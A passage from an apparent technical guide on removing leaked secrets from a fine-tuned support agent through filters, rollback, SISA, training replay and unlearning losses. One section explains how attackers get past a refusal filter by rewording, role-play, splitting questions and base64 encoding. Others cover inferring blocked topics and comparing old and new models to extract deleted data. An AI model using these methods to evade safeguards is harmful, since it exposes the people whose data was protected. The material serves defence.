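to the loss, where d is the distance between the two embeddings (one minus their cosine similarity), and y is 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for a look-alike. At a distance of 0.3, a paraphrase adds 0.09, and training pulls the two sentences together. A look-alike at the same distance adds 0.04, and training pushes the pair apart until they are 0.5 from each other, where the penalty reaches zero.

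To block a secret, the operator embeds a question about it and stores the result. When a user sends a prompt, the filter embeds the prompt and finds the most similar stored question. If the similarity reaches a threshold, which Bae and colleagues set at 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the benchmark, the user gets a stock refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise the model answers as usual. The model's weights never change, so blocking one question affects the answers to others only when the filter blocks them by mistake.

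Training the filter on look-alikes made its refusals much more accurate. Averaged over four benchmarks, it caught 93% of the questions it should have refused, and 90% of its refusals were correct. When Bae and colleagues replaced the look-alikes with random unrelated questions, the filter caught nearly everything it should have, but only 58% of its refusals were correct.

The longest test had ten rounds, each simulating requests from three more real people to block ten facts about them. It measured how much the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model overlapped with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. After the last round, the overlap on blocked questions was 0.61 without the filter and 0.09 with it. With the filter, the overlap stayed at 0.61 for people who had made no request, and fell by between 0.02 and 0.04 on other facts about the people who had. By then, three of the methods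 that edit weights had damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on everything.

They also ran three rounds on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on information about invented authors and must then forget some of them. This setup is closer to the support agent's situation. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the filter cut the overlap on blocked questions from 0.51 to 0.04, while the score on the remaining authors fell from 0.97 to 0.96.

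In the ten-round test, adding a round of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3 to 5.5 minutes for the methods that edit weights or adapters. The filter added 0.01 seconds to each user query. The ten rounds covered only 300 facts, and Bae and colleagues have not tested the filter's accuracy on thousands of requests. When they timed the lookup on a list of a million entries, an exact search took 0.62 seconds per query. An approximate search took 0.12 seconds but found only about 79% of the closest matches, so it could miss the one request that should have triggered a refusal.

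### What gets past a filter

An attacker can get past a filter that catches 93% of forbidden questions by rewording the question and asking again. If each new wording had an independent 7% chance of getting through, ten wordings would give a 52% chance that at least one did. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the model might not answer correctly even if a question gets through. Still, the company should probably limit how often one user can trigger refusals.

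Deliberately disguised prompts get past the filter more often than reworded ones. Bae and colleagues tried several disguises on the final round of the ten-round test, with a threshold of 0.8, stricter than the 0.9 they had used there before. The filter caught 78% of prompts that asked the model to play a role, but only 41% of those that split the question into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and 65%, but presumably also caused more wrong refusals. Prompts in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, mostly got through because the embedder can't capture their meaning.

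CURaTE also checks only the model's inputs, and an agent can reveal a secret that nobody asked about. The support agent might write the key into a sample configuration file while helping a customer with something else. Until the owner revokes the key, the company can search the agent's outputs for it before they reach the user. The search has to decode the text first, because a third of the exposed credentials that Demir and colleagues found on websites were in base64 or another simple encoding. A string search is of little use for the diagnosis.

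### Copies outside the filter, and the list itself

A filter protects only the copies of the model that run behind it. Someone who steals a checkpoint can run it without the filter, and so can an employee who loads an old backup for testing. Models the company has distilled from the agent need their own filters.

This is also true of more elaborate methods. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, use a similar check on incoming questions. When it finds a match, they alter the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to make the answer meant to be forgotten less likely. Adding only an instruction to refuse left that likelihood largely unchanged. Their method kept working over ten successive requests, but they acknowledge that anyone who has the weights, or who removes the stored data,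 gets the original model back.

They also warn that the stored data needs protection, since it derives from what the model is supposed to forget. A thief who gets a list of blocked topics learns where to look. How much else the list reveals depends on how the company words the entries. CURaTE can store a question without its answer, so an entry for "Which illness does Maria have?" suggests that Maria is ill but doesn't name the illness. An entry asking whether the company will merge with its largest competitor reveals nearly the whole secret.

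Someone who can't see the list may be able to reconstruct it from the refusals. If the agent denies plans to merge with nine competitors but declines to discuss the tenth, the user has probably learned the secret. Turani and colleagues measured a related effect. Their method made forgotten texts look less familiar to the model than texts it was never trained on, which defeated most standard tests for training data. An attacker who knew about the method could reverse those tests and pick out the forgotten texts with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

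Broader rules reduce both risks. The company can block questions about a merger with any competitor and about any employee's health, which a support agent has no reason to discuss. Neither the list nor the pattern of refusals would then single out Maria or the merger partner. The CNIL likewise prefers general rules against generating personal data to a simple blacklist, according to PPC Land.

### Which secrets still need a change to the weights

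Once the owner has revoked the key and checked that it no longer works, the company can leave it in the weights. If the company can't be sure that a secret no longer works, as with a reused password, it should treat that secret like the diagnosis.

For the merger, the decision depends on where the thirty or so checkpoints are. If they are all on servers the company controls, a filter may be enough for twenty days, and an edit to the weights that took a month to make and test would come too late. If the company has given copies to customers or contractors, it needs to withdraw or replace them immediately.

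The diagnosis requires changing the weights even if no copy of them has left the company, because a filter would have to work for as long as any copy exists. Once the filter is in place and every copy is accounted for, the company can take days or weeks to choose and test a method. It should keep the nightly training paused in the meantime.

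## Rolling back to a clean checkpoint and training forward again

The most direct way to remove the diagnosis is to return to weights that never held it. The company restores the clean checkpoint from day 9, removes the offending tickets from the day-10 logs, and repeats every night of training since. If nothing else in the logs depends on the diagnosis, this is exact unlearning. The same run also removes the key and the merger.

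Papers on unlearning often start by ruling out retraining. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call it computationally prohibitive. That is fair for the case they describe, private or copyrighted text in a web-scale pretraining corpus, because removing a page the model trained on early means repeating nearly all of pretraining. An agent learns a deployment secret after pretraining, so the amount of training to repeat depends on how much has happened since it learned the secret.

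### The compute for thirty nights

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the token, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the weights. If the support agent trains on 50 million tokens a night, one night takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

and thirty nights take 7.2 × 10¹⁹. A single GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours. Eight of them would take a little over six hours.

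Pretraining takes far more computation. OLMo-2-7B, one of the models that Rezaei and colleagues used, is slightly smaller than the support agent and was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the thirty nights, and would take the same GPU 13 years. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, about 500,000 times the support company's total. Developers have trained larger models since.

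Each night of delay adds 100 minutes of GPU time to the rebuild. If the company had taken a year to notice the secrets, the rebuild would need 25 days on one GPU, or about three days on eight. Most companies that can train an 8-billion-parameter model could still afford that.

### What the formula leaves out

The company can roll back only if it has kept an earlier checkpoint. At two bytes per parameter, the agent's weights take up 16 gigabytes. AdamW, a common training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, which it needs to resume where it left off. A full checkpoint therefore takes up about 48 gigabytes, and forty nightly checkpoints take up about 2 terabytes, which is cheap to store.

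The logs take up much less space but are harder to justify keeping, because they are full of customers' data. If the company deletes logs after two weeks, on day 40 it can't repeat the nightly training from before about day 26, so it would have to skip those nights and lose whatever the agent learned from them. The company has to weigh the risk of storing old logs against the risk of being unable to retrain with one of them left out.

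The rebuilt agent also needs testing before release, just as Cursor tests each new version of Composer. Retraining in a different random order produces a somewhat different agent, which may not behave in all the ways staff approved in the old one. Staff need to check its answers to customers and repeat the tests for the three secrets.

Customers still need an agent during the rebuild. The company can keep the day-40 agent running behind a filter, or it can put the day-9 checkpoint into service, which contains none of the secrets but predates a price change on day 20. Rezaei and colleagues note that a developer who keeps using an old checkpoint loses everything the model has learned since. For a support agent, though, a month of logs may add little. If the day-9 agent answers customers nearly as well, the company can keep it and skip the retraining.

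Finally, the rebuild does not clean models that the company distilled from the tainted agent, or adapters that it trained on top of the tainted weights. The company has to withdraw these and remake them from the rebuilt agent, and each needs its own compute and tests.

### Logs written by an agent that knew the secret

Unlike a model trained on fixed web pages, the support agent wrote part of its own training data. From day 11, its replies came from weights that may have held the secrets, and those replies went into the next night's training. If the agent typed the key into a sample configuration file on day 20, that day's log is a second source of the key, and retraining on it would put the key back into the weights.

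A string search can find that copy, but traces of the other two secrets are harder to find. The agent may have become evasive whenever a customer mentioned the merger partner, or may have started sending Maria's tickets to a colleague because it had learned that she was ill. Logs of this behavior don't contain the secrets themselves, but they might have been different if the secrets had been different. In that case, the retained data depends on the secrets, and exact unlearning no longer guarantees their removal.

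The company also can't regenerate the logs as they would have been, because nobody knows what customers would have written if the agent had replied differently. Xu and colleagues, who propose replaying the history without the secret, advise specifying which events can be replayed and how to compare the resulting histories. The company can replay each customer's opening message to the support agent with some confidence, but everything after the agent's first reply is doubtful.

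The company has a few partial remedies. It can give the agent's own words zero weight in the loss, so that the rebuilt agent learns only from what people wrote. The agent then loses some useful practice, and it can still learn from its old words when customers quote them. The company could also have the day-9 checkpoint rewrite the agent's replies, although the customers' next messages may not fit the new replies. A cruder remedy is to drop every conversation that involves Maria, her team or the merger partner, which probably removes little useful training data if there are only a few hundred of them. Whichever remedy it chooses, the company should repeat its multiple-choice tests on the rebuilt agent, with the day-9 checkpoint as the control.

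Agents that learn from rewards are harder to retrain after a rollback. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor releases Composer so often partly to keep its training data "on-policy", meaning that the model in training is the same one that generated the data. They expect training on another model's output to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor rolled Composer back by thirty days, it would have logs from up to about 140 later versions, all off-policy for the restored one. It could gather fresh on-policy data only as fast as people used the product. A developer in this position might therefore need weeks to catch up, even with spare compute.

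### Dividing the data in advance

A developer who expects deletion requests can arrange training so that each one affects less of it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced the best-known arrangement, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data into S shards, with each record in only one shard.
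2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
3. Within a shard, the developer divides the data into R slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, then on the first three, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
4. In use, every model makes a prediction, and the system takes a majority vote or an average.
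5. To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, restores the checkpoint from before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the record.

cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post on the method, compares retraining on 99,999 records, when the affected shard is a tenth of the data, with retraining on 999,999. For one deletion, S shards make retraining S times faster. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate, because they land in different shards. If K requests arrive together and fall at random, the expected share of the data that needs retraining is about

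1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ.

With 20 shards, three deletion requests affect 14% of the data and sixty affect 95%. Sixty requests is three per shard, which is about where Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping.

Slicing alone can't make retraining more than 1.5 times faster on average for a record in a random slice. Each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the last stages take the most computation, and a deletion almost always means repeating them. With R slices, the expected work is 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the full training. If the record is in the last slice, retraining is (R + 1)/2 times faster, or about 25 times with 50 slices.

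Bourtoule and colleagues tested classifiers whose training data was split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch after 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster after 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining after 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster. Top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions, fell by 19 percentage points because each shard had too few examples of each category to train a good model. Starting every shard's model from one already trained on public data mostly solved this, and in one such test with 10 shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point.

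The support agent also starts from a pretrained model, which is encouraging. But every reply would require running twenty full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which would make the service about twenty times as expensive, although adapters can make the separate parts much smaller. The agent's own logs would also break the isolation between shards. If the model for shard 3 has learned the key, the combined agent may write it in a reply, and that reply may go into shard 7 the same night.

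The company's nightly checkpoints already provide most of the benefit of slicing. Since it trains each night only on new logs, later nights require no more training than earlier ones, and it can do better than the 1.5 limit. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to want deleted. The support company might hold back tickets about health or finance and train on them last, so that a rollback would repeat very little training.

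### Replaying the training log

Ordinary retraining gives a model that could have resulted from training without the secret. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) aims more specifically to repeat the original training run exactly, omitting only the deleted records.

The final weights depend on many details of training, such as the order of the examples, the random numbers and the size of each update. Abdullah X's system records these details during training. For each small batch, it saves a 32-byte record with the random seed, the learning rate (which scales the update), the step number and some checks for corruption. A separate file lists the examples in each batch. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the two files took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

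When a deletion request arrives, the system finds the first training step that used a deleted example and restores the latest checkpoint from before that step. It makes a copy of the training data without the deleted examples, then replays the training log from that checkpoint. Wherever the log lists a deleted example, the system substitutes a dummy text with zero weight, so every other example keeps its original place.

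Abdullah X's system adds up the losses in a batch, so removing an example doesn't change how much the others count. Training programs often average the losses instead, in which case removing one of four examples would make each of the other three count for a third of the update rather than a quarter. The system also skips the update for any step that has lost all its examples, because AdamW can change the weights even when there is nothing new to learn from.

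In the largest test, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the training sequences and compared the replayed model with one from a separate run that followed the same rules. All 2,775,208,960 weights were identical, and so was the state of the training algorithm. The two runs shared much of their code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both without showing up in the comparison.

The replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training took 3,183, so replaying saved almost no time. This is expected when deletions are scattered. If m deleted examples fall at random in the training order, the replay repeats about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one example and 95% for twenty. The support company is better off because its three tickets all come from one night. A customer who had written in every few days since day 1 would be a harder case, but even a full replay of forty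 nights would take only 67 hours.

The company can't use this method now because it would have had to set up the log before day 10. Abdullah X has shown exact replay only on single GPUs, with the same hardware and software each time, and only for one deletion request per run. The log also needs protection, since a ticket number may be enough to identify a customer.

Ordinary retraining on clean logs removes the secret just as well as a bit-for-bit replay, but replay also helps the company prove what it did. Thudi and colleagues argued that an owner can submit only a procedure to an audit. An auditor with the log, the clean checkpoint and the remaining data could rerun the replay and expect identical weights. However, Abdullah X's checks don't protect against an operator who falsifies both the log and its recorded fingerprint.

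Exact deletion may also make no visible difference. Abdullah X fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about invented authors, then replayed the training without 400 of them. The model's scores on those 400 questions hardly changed. It may never have learned much about the authors, since the training used very small updates and Abdullah X had not measured what the model knew about them beforehand. A company that doesn't test a model for its secrets before a rebuild will also have trouble interpreting a clean result afterwards.

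### Estimating the secret's effect and subtracting it

Rezaei and colleagues use the clean checkpoint in a cheaper way. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, measures how the secret changes a model that has never seen it, then subtracts that change from the current model. The company would fine-tune a copy of the day-9 checkpoint on the three tickets alone. If θ₀ is the day-9 weights and θ₁ is the weights after this fine-tuning, the difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the "forget vector". The edited agent is

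θ_new = θ_day40 − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀),

where θ₂ comes from fine-tuning the day-9 copy on an equally small sample of the data to keep. The second term helps to preserve the agent's other knowledge. The company would try several values of α and β and keep the pair that scored best. The fine-tuning covers only a handful of tickets, so it would probably take minutes.

An older method calculates the forget vector from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues suspected that this would work less well because the final model has already been trained on the material, and training it further would give a muddled estimate of the material's effect. Calculating the vector from the clean checkpoint worked better on most of their measures.

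The test used a Llama model of the support agent's size, which had learned about all 200 of TOFU's authors and had to forget 20. A second language model judged the answers. Before unlearning, 97% of the answers about those 20 authors were closest to the truth. Afterwards, 18% were closest to the truth and 45% were closest to the retrained reference model's answer. A rival method, RMU, hid the facts slightly more often but matched the reference model in only 12% of cases, largely because the model often refused to answer.

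One of their experiments resembles the company's situation. They taught TOFU to a 1-billion-parameter model and then trained it further on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. The further training alone cut the share of answers closest to the truth from about 95% to 52%. A forget vector computed from a checkpoint saved before TOFU then cut it to 17%, the same as for the reference model, while one from a checkpoint saved after TOFU cut it only to 27%. In another experiment, the model saw TOFU, then the web text, then TOFU again, which is the nearest published case to logs that repeat a secret. Checkpoints from before the first exposure again worked best. The company should therefore use the day-9 checkpoint even if the secrets reappeared later. However, its agent has trained on 1.5 billion tokens since day 9, about 75 times as much text as in these experiments.

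Unlike retraining, subtraction leaves weights that still depend on the secret, because the forget vector is calculated from it. If the estimate is too small, some of the secret remains, and if it is too large, the model assigns the secret an unusually low probability, which an attacker can look for. Rezaei and colleagues saw signs of this overcorrection when they made a 7-billion-parameter model forget four books. On one membership test, where 0.5 is chance, the reference model scored 0.39 and the edited model 0.22. An attacker who reversed the test would score 0.78 against the edited model.

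Retraining takes only 50 GPU-hours, so the support company has little reason to accept an estimate, except perhaps as a stopgap while the retraining runs. The method makes more sense for a developer who has lost the logs or whose model is hundreds of times larger.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even if a rebuilt agent retains nothing of the diagnosis, someone can still discover it by comparing that agent with the earlier version. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed this for classifiers. Their attacker gives the same record to the models from before and after a deletion and compares the probabilities they output. A large difference suggests that the owner deleted that record. To learn what differences to expect, the attacker trains imitation models and deletes records from them.

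On one kind of classifier, the standard attack on the original model alone scored close to 0.5, little better than guessing. An attack that compared the original and retrained models scored 0.89. This attack still worked when the owner added new records during the same retraining. It was harder when the owner deleted many records at once. It was also harder when the owner used SISA, probably because averaging over several models reduces the effect of any one record. When the models returned only a label, without probabilities, the score fell to about 0.5.

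That attack reveals only whether a record was in the training data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used a similar comparison to recover the text itself. At each step, their attacker scores every possible next token with

log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the models before and after unlearning. With w above 1, the formula exaggerates whatever the deleted data had contributed. The attacker ignores tokens that the old model considers very unlikely, which keeps the text coherent.

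Suppose an attacker prompts both versions of the support agent with "Maria's diagnosis is". The old agent gives diabetes 35% and asthma 30%, so an attacker with only the old agent would guess diabetes. The rebuilt agent gives diabetes 40%, because diabetes is common, and asthma 5%. With w = 2, a token's score is equivalent to p_old²/p_new, which is about 0.3 for diabetes and 1.8 for asthma. The attacker now picks asthma, which is the diagnosis in the deleted ticket.

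Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 invented medical records, with an attacker who might know a patient's name, birth date and visit date. The retrained model alone never reproduced a record's text exactly. The old model alone reproduced 14% of the deleted records exactly, and using both models together raised that to 21%. On news articles, using both raised the rate from 10% to 22% for a small model and from 38% to 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorized more to begin with.

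The defences tested were weak. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as had been deleted reduced extraction only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked only at levels that left the model barely better than it was before fine-tuning.

These attacks are consistent with the definition of removal, because the new weights alone still carry no information about the deleted text. The old copy contains that information, and comparing it with the new model makes the information easier to extract. The day-9 checkpoint could probably be used for the comparison instead, so someone with backups from days 9 and 10 may not need the rebuilt agent.

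Once the rebuilt agent has passed its tests, the company should destroy every checkpoint from days 10 to 40, including the backups. It should also stop returning token probabilities to users, although someone may already have saved some from the old agent. If a copy of the old agent has left the company's control, publicly releasing the rebuilt agent's weights would let whoever holds that copy compare the two. The company may still have to replace its customers' copies, but it should let as few people as possible have both versions.

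### Orders to delete models

Some authorities have required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Under a similar order, the support company would have to delete every checkpoint from day 10 onwards, but it could argue for keeping the one from day 9.

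South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won (roughly $93,000) in 2021 over its chatbot Iruda. The company had trained Iruda on private messages that around 600,000 people had submitted to its other apps, and it had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda's replies also came from a database of about 100 million real messages, so it could repeat someone's words even if the model had not memorized them. Before the fine, Scatter Lab had said it would discard the database and the model.

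In the European Union, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, from the weights or through queries, is insignificant. A regulator that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, limit the model's use, or order the erasure of part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if proportionate. A company that can retrain cheaply from a clean checkpoint has a good argument that deleting the whole model would be disproportionate.

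Courts sometimes overturn such decisions. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that the decision was set aside after a legal challenge.

Developers have promised their users less than these orders require. In August 2025 Anthropic told users of its consumer products that if they switched off training, it would stop using their chats for future models, but their data would remain in models it had already trained and in training runs already under way. Cursor stated on its security page in 2025 that if a user deleted their account, it would leave the deleted data out of later models but would not immediately retrain existing ones. Under terms like these, a secret can stay in a model's weights for as long as the developer keeps that model.

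## Editing the weights: how approximate unlearning works

A rollback needs a clean checkpoint and the logs that came after it. Suppose the support company has neither, because it overwrote the saved weights each night and deleted its training logs after two weeks. It still has the day-40 agent and a copy of Maria's ticket, so it can try to train her diagnosis out of the weights. Developers of much larger models may have to try the same thing even with good records, because they can't afford to retrain.

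*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes deleting personal data as the most viable use of unlearning, since the target is a specific piece of data rather than a broad ability. It also warns that knowledge in a model is entangled, which makes side effects hard to predict.

Most methods fine-tune the model on an unusual loss. Xu and colleagues write its general form as

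J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω,

where L_f is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, L_r is low when it still does well on the retain set, and Ω is an optional penalty for moving the weights far from where they started. The numbers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. The methods below differ mainly in L_f.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training lowers a text's loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, in the hope of undoing the original training. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write the loss as

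L_diff = −L(forget set) + L(retain set),

where L is the average loss. For each forget example, they also draw one retain example at random, so the compute grows with the size of the forget set and not with the whole dataset.

The trouble is that −log p has no upper limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traces the damage to the size of the updates. Gradient ascent pushes down a token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the agent gives "asthma" a probability of 99%, the push is 0.01, and once the probability has fallen to 1%, the push is 0.99. The push grows as the agent becomes less likely to name the illness, and it never fades, so the weights keep changing until the model writes gibberish.

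When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget 1% of the data in TOFU, the model came closest to the retrained reference model at the sixth step and then quickly got worse. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop. Adding the retain term helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the retain loss can't fall below zero while the forget loss can rise without limit.

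The two terms can also conflict. A forget record about Maria's illness and a retain record about a colleague's rely on many of the same weights, so raising the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. Ren and colleagues describe a remedy by Bu and colleagues, which scales both gradients to length one and moves the weights in the direction opposite to

g = g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖,

where g_r and g_f are the gradients of the loss on the retain and forget sets. A small enough step lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss at the same time. But both changes are proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. If the records are so alike that cos θ is 0.95, a step achieves only a twentieth of what it would if the gradients were at right angles.

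Even if training goes smoothly, the secret may remain in the weights. Training can make "asthma" less likely after "Maria's diagnosis is" by weakening the link between Maria and asthma, or by adding a new signal that cancels the link just before the output. Both lower the probability equally, so the loss doesn't favor erasing the link over canceling it.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop pushing once the model has moved far enough. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning and compare the probabilities that the two models give the forget answer. If r is the current model's probability divided by the frozen copy's, the loss is the average over the forget set of

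L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number the developer chooses. Its gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start the two models are identical, so r and W are both 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. Suppose that after some training, each token of a 20-token answer has become ten times less likely. Then r is 10⁻²⁰. With β = 0.1, r^β is 0.01 and W is about 0.02, so the push on that answer has fallen by 98%. Setting β close to zero would make NPO behave almost like gradient ascent.

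Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the movement by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly double it under NPO. They also had a 7-billion-parameter model forget a tenth of TOFU. Of the methods they tested, only NPO with a retain term came statistically close to the reference model while keeping most of the model's abilities.

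The fading makes unlearning less thorough. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes more of the targeted data than NPO does.

 

The weight W depends only on how likely the model is to give the answer. Training therefore nearly stops once the model no longer gives it, even if the link between Maria and asthma is still in the model's parameters.

Lowering one answer's probability raises others, because the probabilities must add up to one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this the "probability seesaw" in *ReLearn*. In their examples, the model first switched to its second choice, which could be just as sensitive. For Maria, that might be "a chronic lung condition". With more training, the probability spread over random tokens and the text became incoherent.

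The replacement may also be false. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient difference and NPO to two models of the support agent's size, and found that the models made up answers about the forgotten authors instead of declining. An agent that makes up an illness for Maria could still harm her.

### RMU: scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the model instead of on its answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that forget texts produce a meaningless activation there. With the retain term added, the loss is

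L_RMU = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the layer's activation on text x, h₀(x) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and u is a random direction chosen in advance. The number c sets how far to push along u, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The loss can't fall below zero, so RMU lacks the runaway push of gradient ascent.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that RMU's push on the activations makes the model less confident in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also reports that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. An adaptive version, which scales the push to the size of the original activations, works in most layers.

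Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. One version of their method, CUT, replaces the random direction with one computed from two prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the subject. They found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, which would leave the other 29 layers of a 32-layer model unchanged.

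This is the main reason to doubt that such a method removes a secret. If the weights that link Maria to asthma are in the later layers, they are unchanged, and the scrambled activation merely fails to trigger them. A prompt whose activations pass through the edited layers unscrambled might still bring out the diagnosis. Ren and colleagues therefore class RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal. However, Li and colleagues found that simple probes trained on CUT's activations recovered little.

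CUT also removed more than intended. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text, so training on it did little to preserve those subjects.

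### Training on a different answer

A developer can also keep the question and train the model on a new answer. Maini and colleagues used 100 versions of "I do not know the answer", with the loss

L_idk = L(retain set) + L(forget questions with new answers).

Both terms are ordinary training losses, so this method doesn't have the runaway updates of gradient ascent either. It can still change answers to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

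Xu, Zhao and colleagues train the model on answers that are vague but relevant. If asked how fans can contact an author, the model might mention the usual electronic channels without giving the email address. A language model writes the new answers and checks each one for private details. In a test on invented private facts, their model forgot 88% of what it should have forgotten and kept 74% of what it should have kept. A model trained using NPO with a retain term forgot 99% but kept only 45%. Their model remained about as fluent as before, while NPO's answers to questions about the forgotten facts were mostly unreadable.

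Some developers instead train the model on specific wrong answers. Teaching the agent a false diagnosis for Maria would be a poor choice for the same reason that NPO's made-up answers are a problem.

Training on any of these new answers makes it more likely than the old one but never directly targets the old one. If the vague answer gets 95% of the probability, most of the other 5% could still be on "asthma". The agent would rarely say it, but someone comparing the probabilities of different illnesses could identify it.

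### Unlearning Maria's diagnosis

The company might choose NPO with a retain term. For the text to unlearn, it would start with the sentences in Maria's ticket that state the diagnosis, then add any other records that hint at it. It should apply the NPO loss only to the words that reveal the illness, because otherwise the agent would also learn to avoid harmless phrases such as "Maria has".

If the forget set contains only the ticket's wording, the agent may still answer other questions about Maria's health. Xu, Zhao and colleagues write four kinds of variation for each question, which the company could adapt:

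- a simple rewording, such as "Can you tell me what Maria has been diagnosed with?"
- a question with some context, such as "I'm arranging cover for Maria. What is her condition?"
- a version with typing errors or stray words
- a question that approaches the fact differently, such as "Does Maria's illness affect her breathing?"

The company should keep some wordings out of training to use as tests. It should also generate the wordings on its own servers, since sending the diagnosis to an outside model would create another copy of it. Every NPO training pair must contain the true answer, so the finished file repeats the secret throughout and has to be deleted afterwards.

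Sources disagree about what the retain set should contain. Maini and colleagues suggest data close in meaning to the forget set, because nearby knowledge suffers most. Li and colleagues got better results with unrelated text, because closely related text retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. But they were removing a whole field, and a paper on ordinary virology may well contain some of the knowledge they wanted to remove. A single diagnosis is easier to separate from related data, so the company can probably use similar records safely if none of them mentions Maria's health. The retain set could include her job and working hours, colleagues' records in the same format, and general facts about asthma, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid the word "asthma".

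The remaining choice is how aggressively to unlearn, which depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight of the retain term. When Zhang and colleagues raised that weight from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its abilities and matched the reference model better on the forgotten facts. Raising it from 2 to 5 preserved still more ability but weakened the forgetting.

The company can test unlearning on an invented employee first. It trains a copy of the day-40 agent on a few tickets about her illness, makes the copy unlearn them, and compares the result with the original day-40 agent, which was never trained on them. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) similarly chose its settings on one topic, the Challenger disaster, before applying them to others.

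For the real run, the company can save a copy of the model every few steps and test each one. Suppose the agent gives asthma a probability of 80% when asked about Maria, and 5% when asked about employees whose health never appeared in the logs. The target for Maria is then about 5%. Going much lower would repeat the overcorrection that Rezaei and colleagues saw with forget vectors. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also warns that unlearning past a certain point makes the forgotten data more noticeable.

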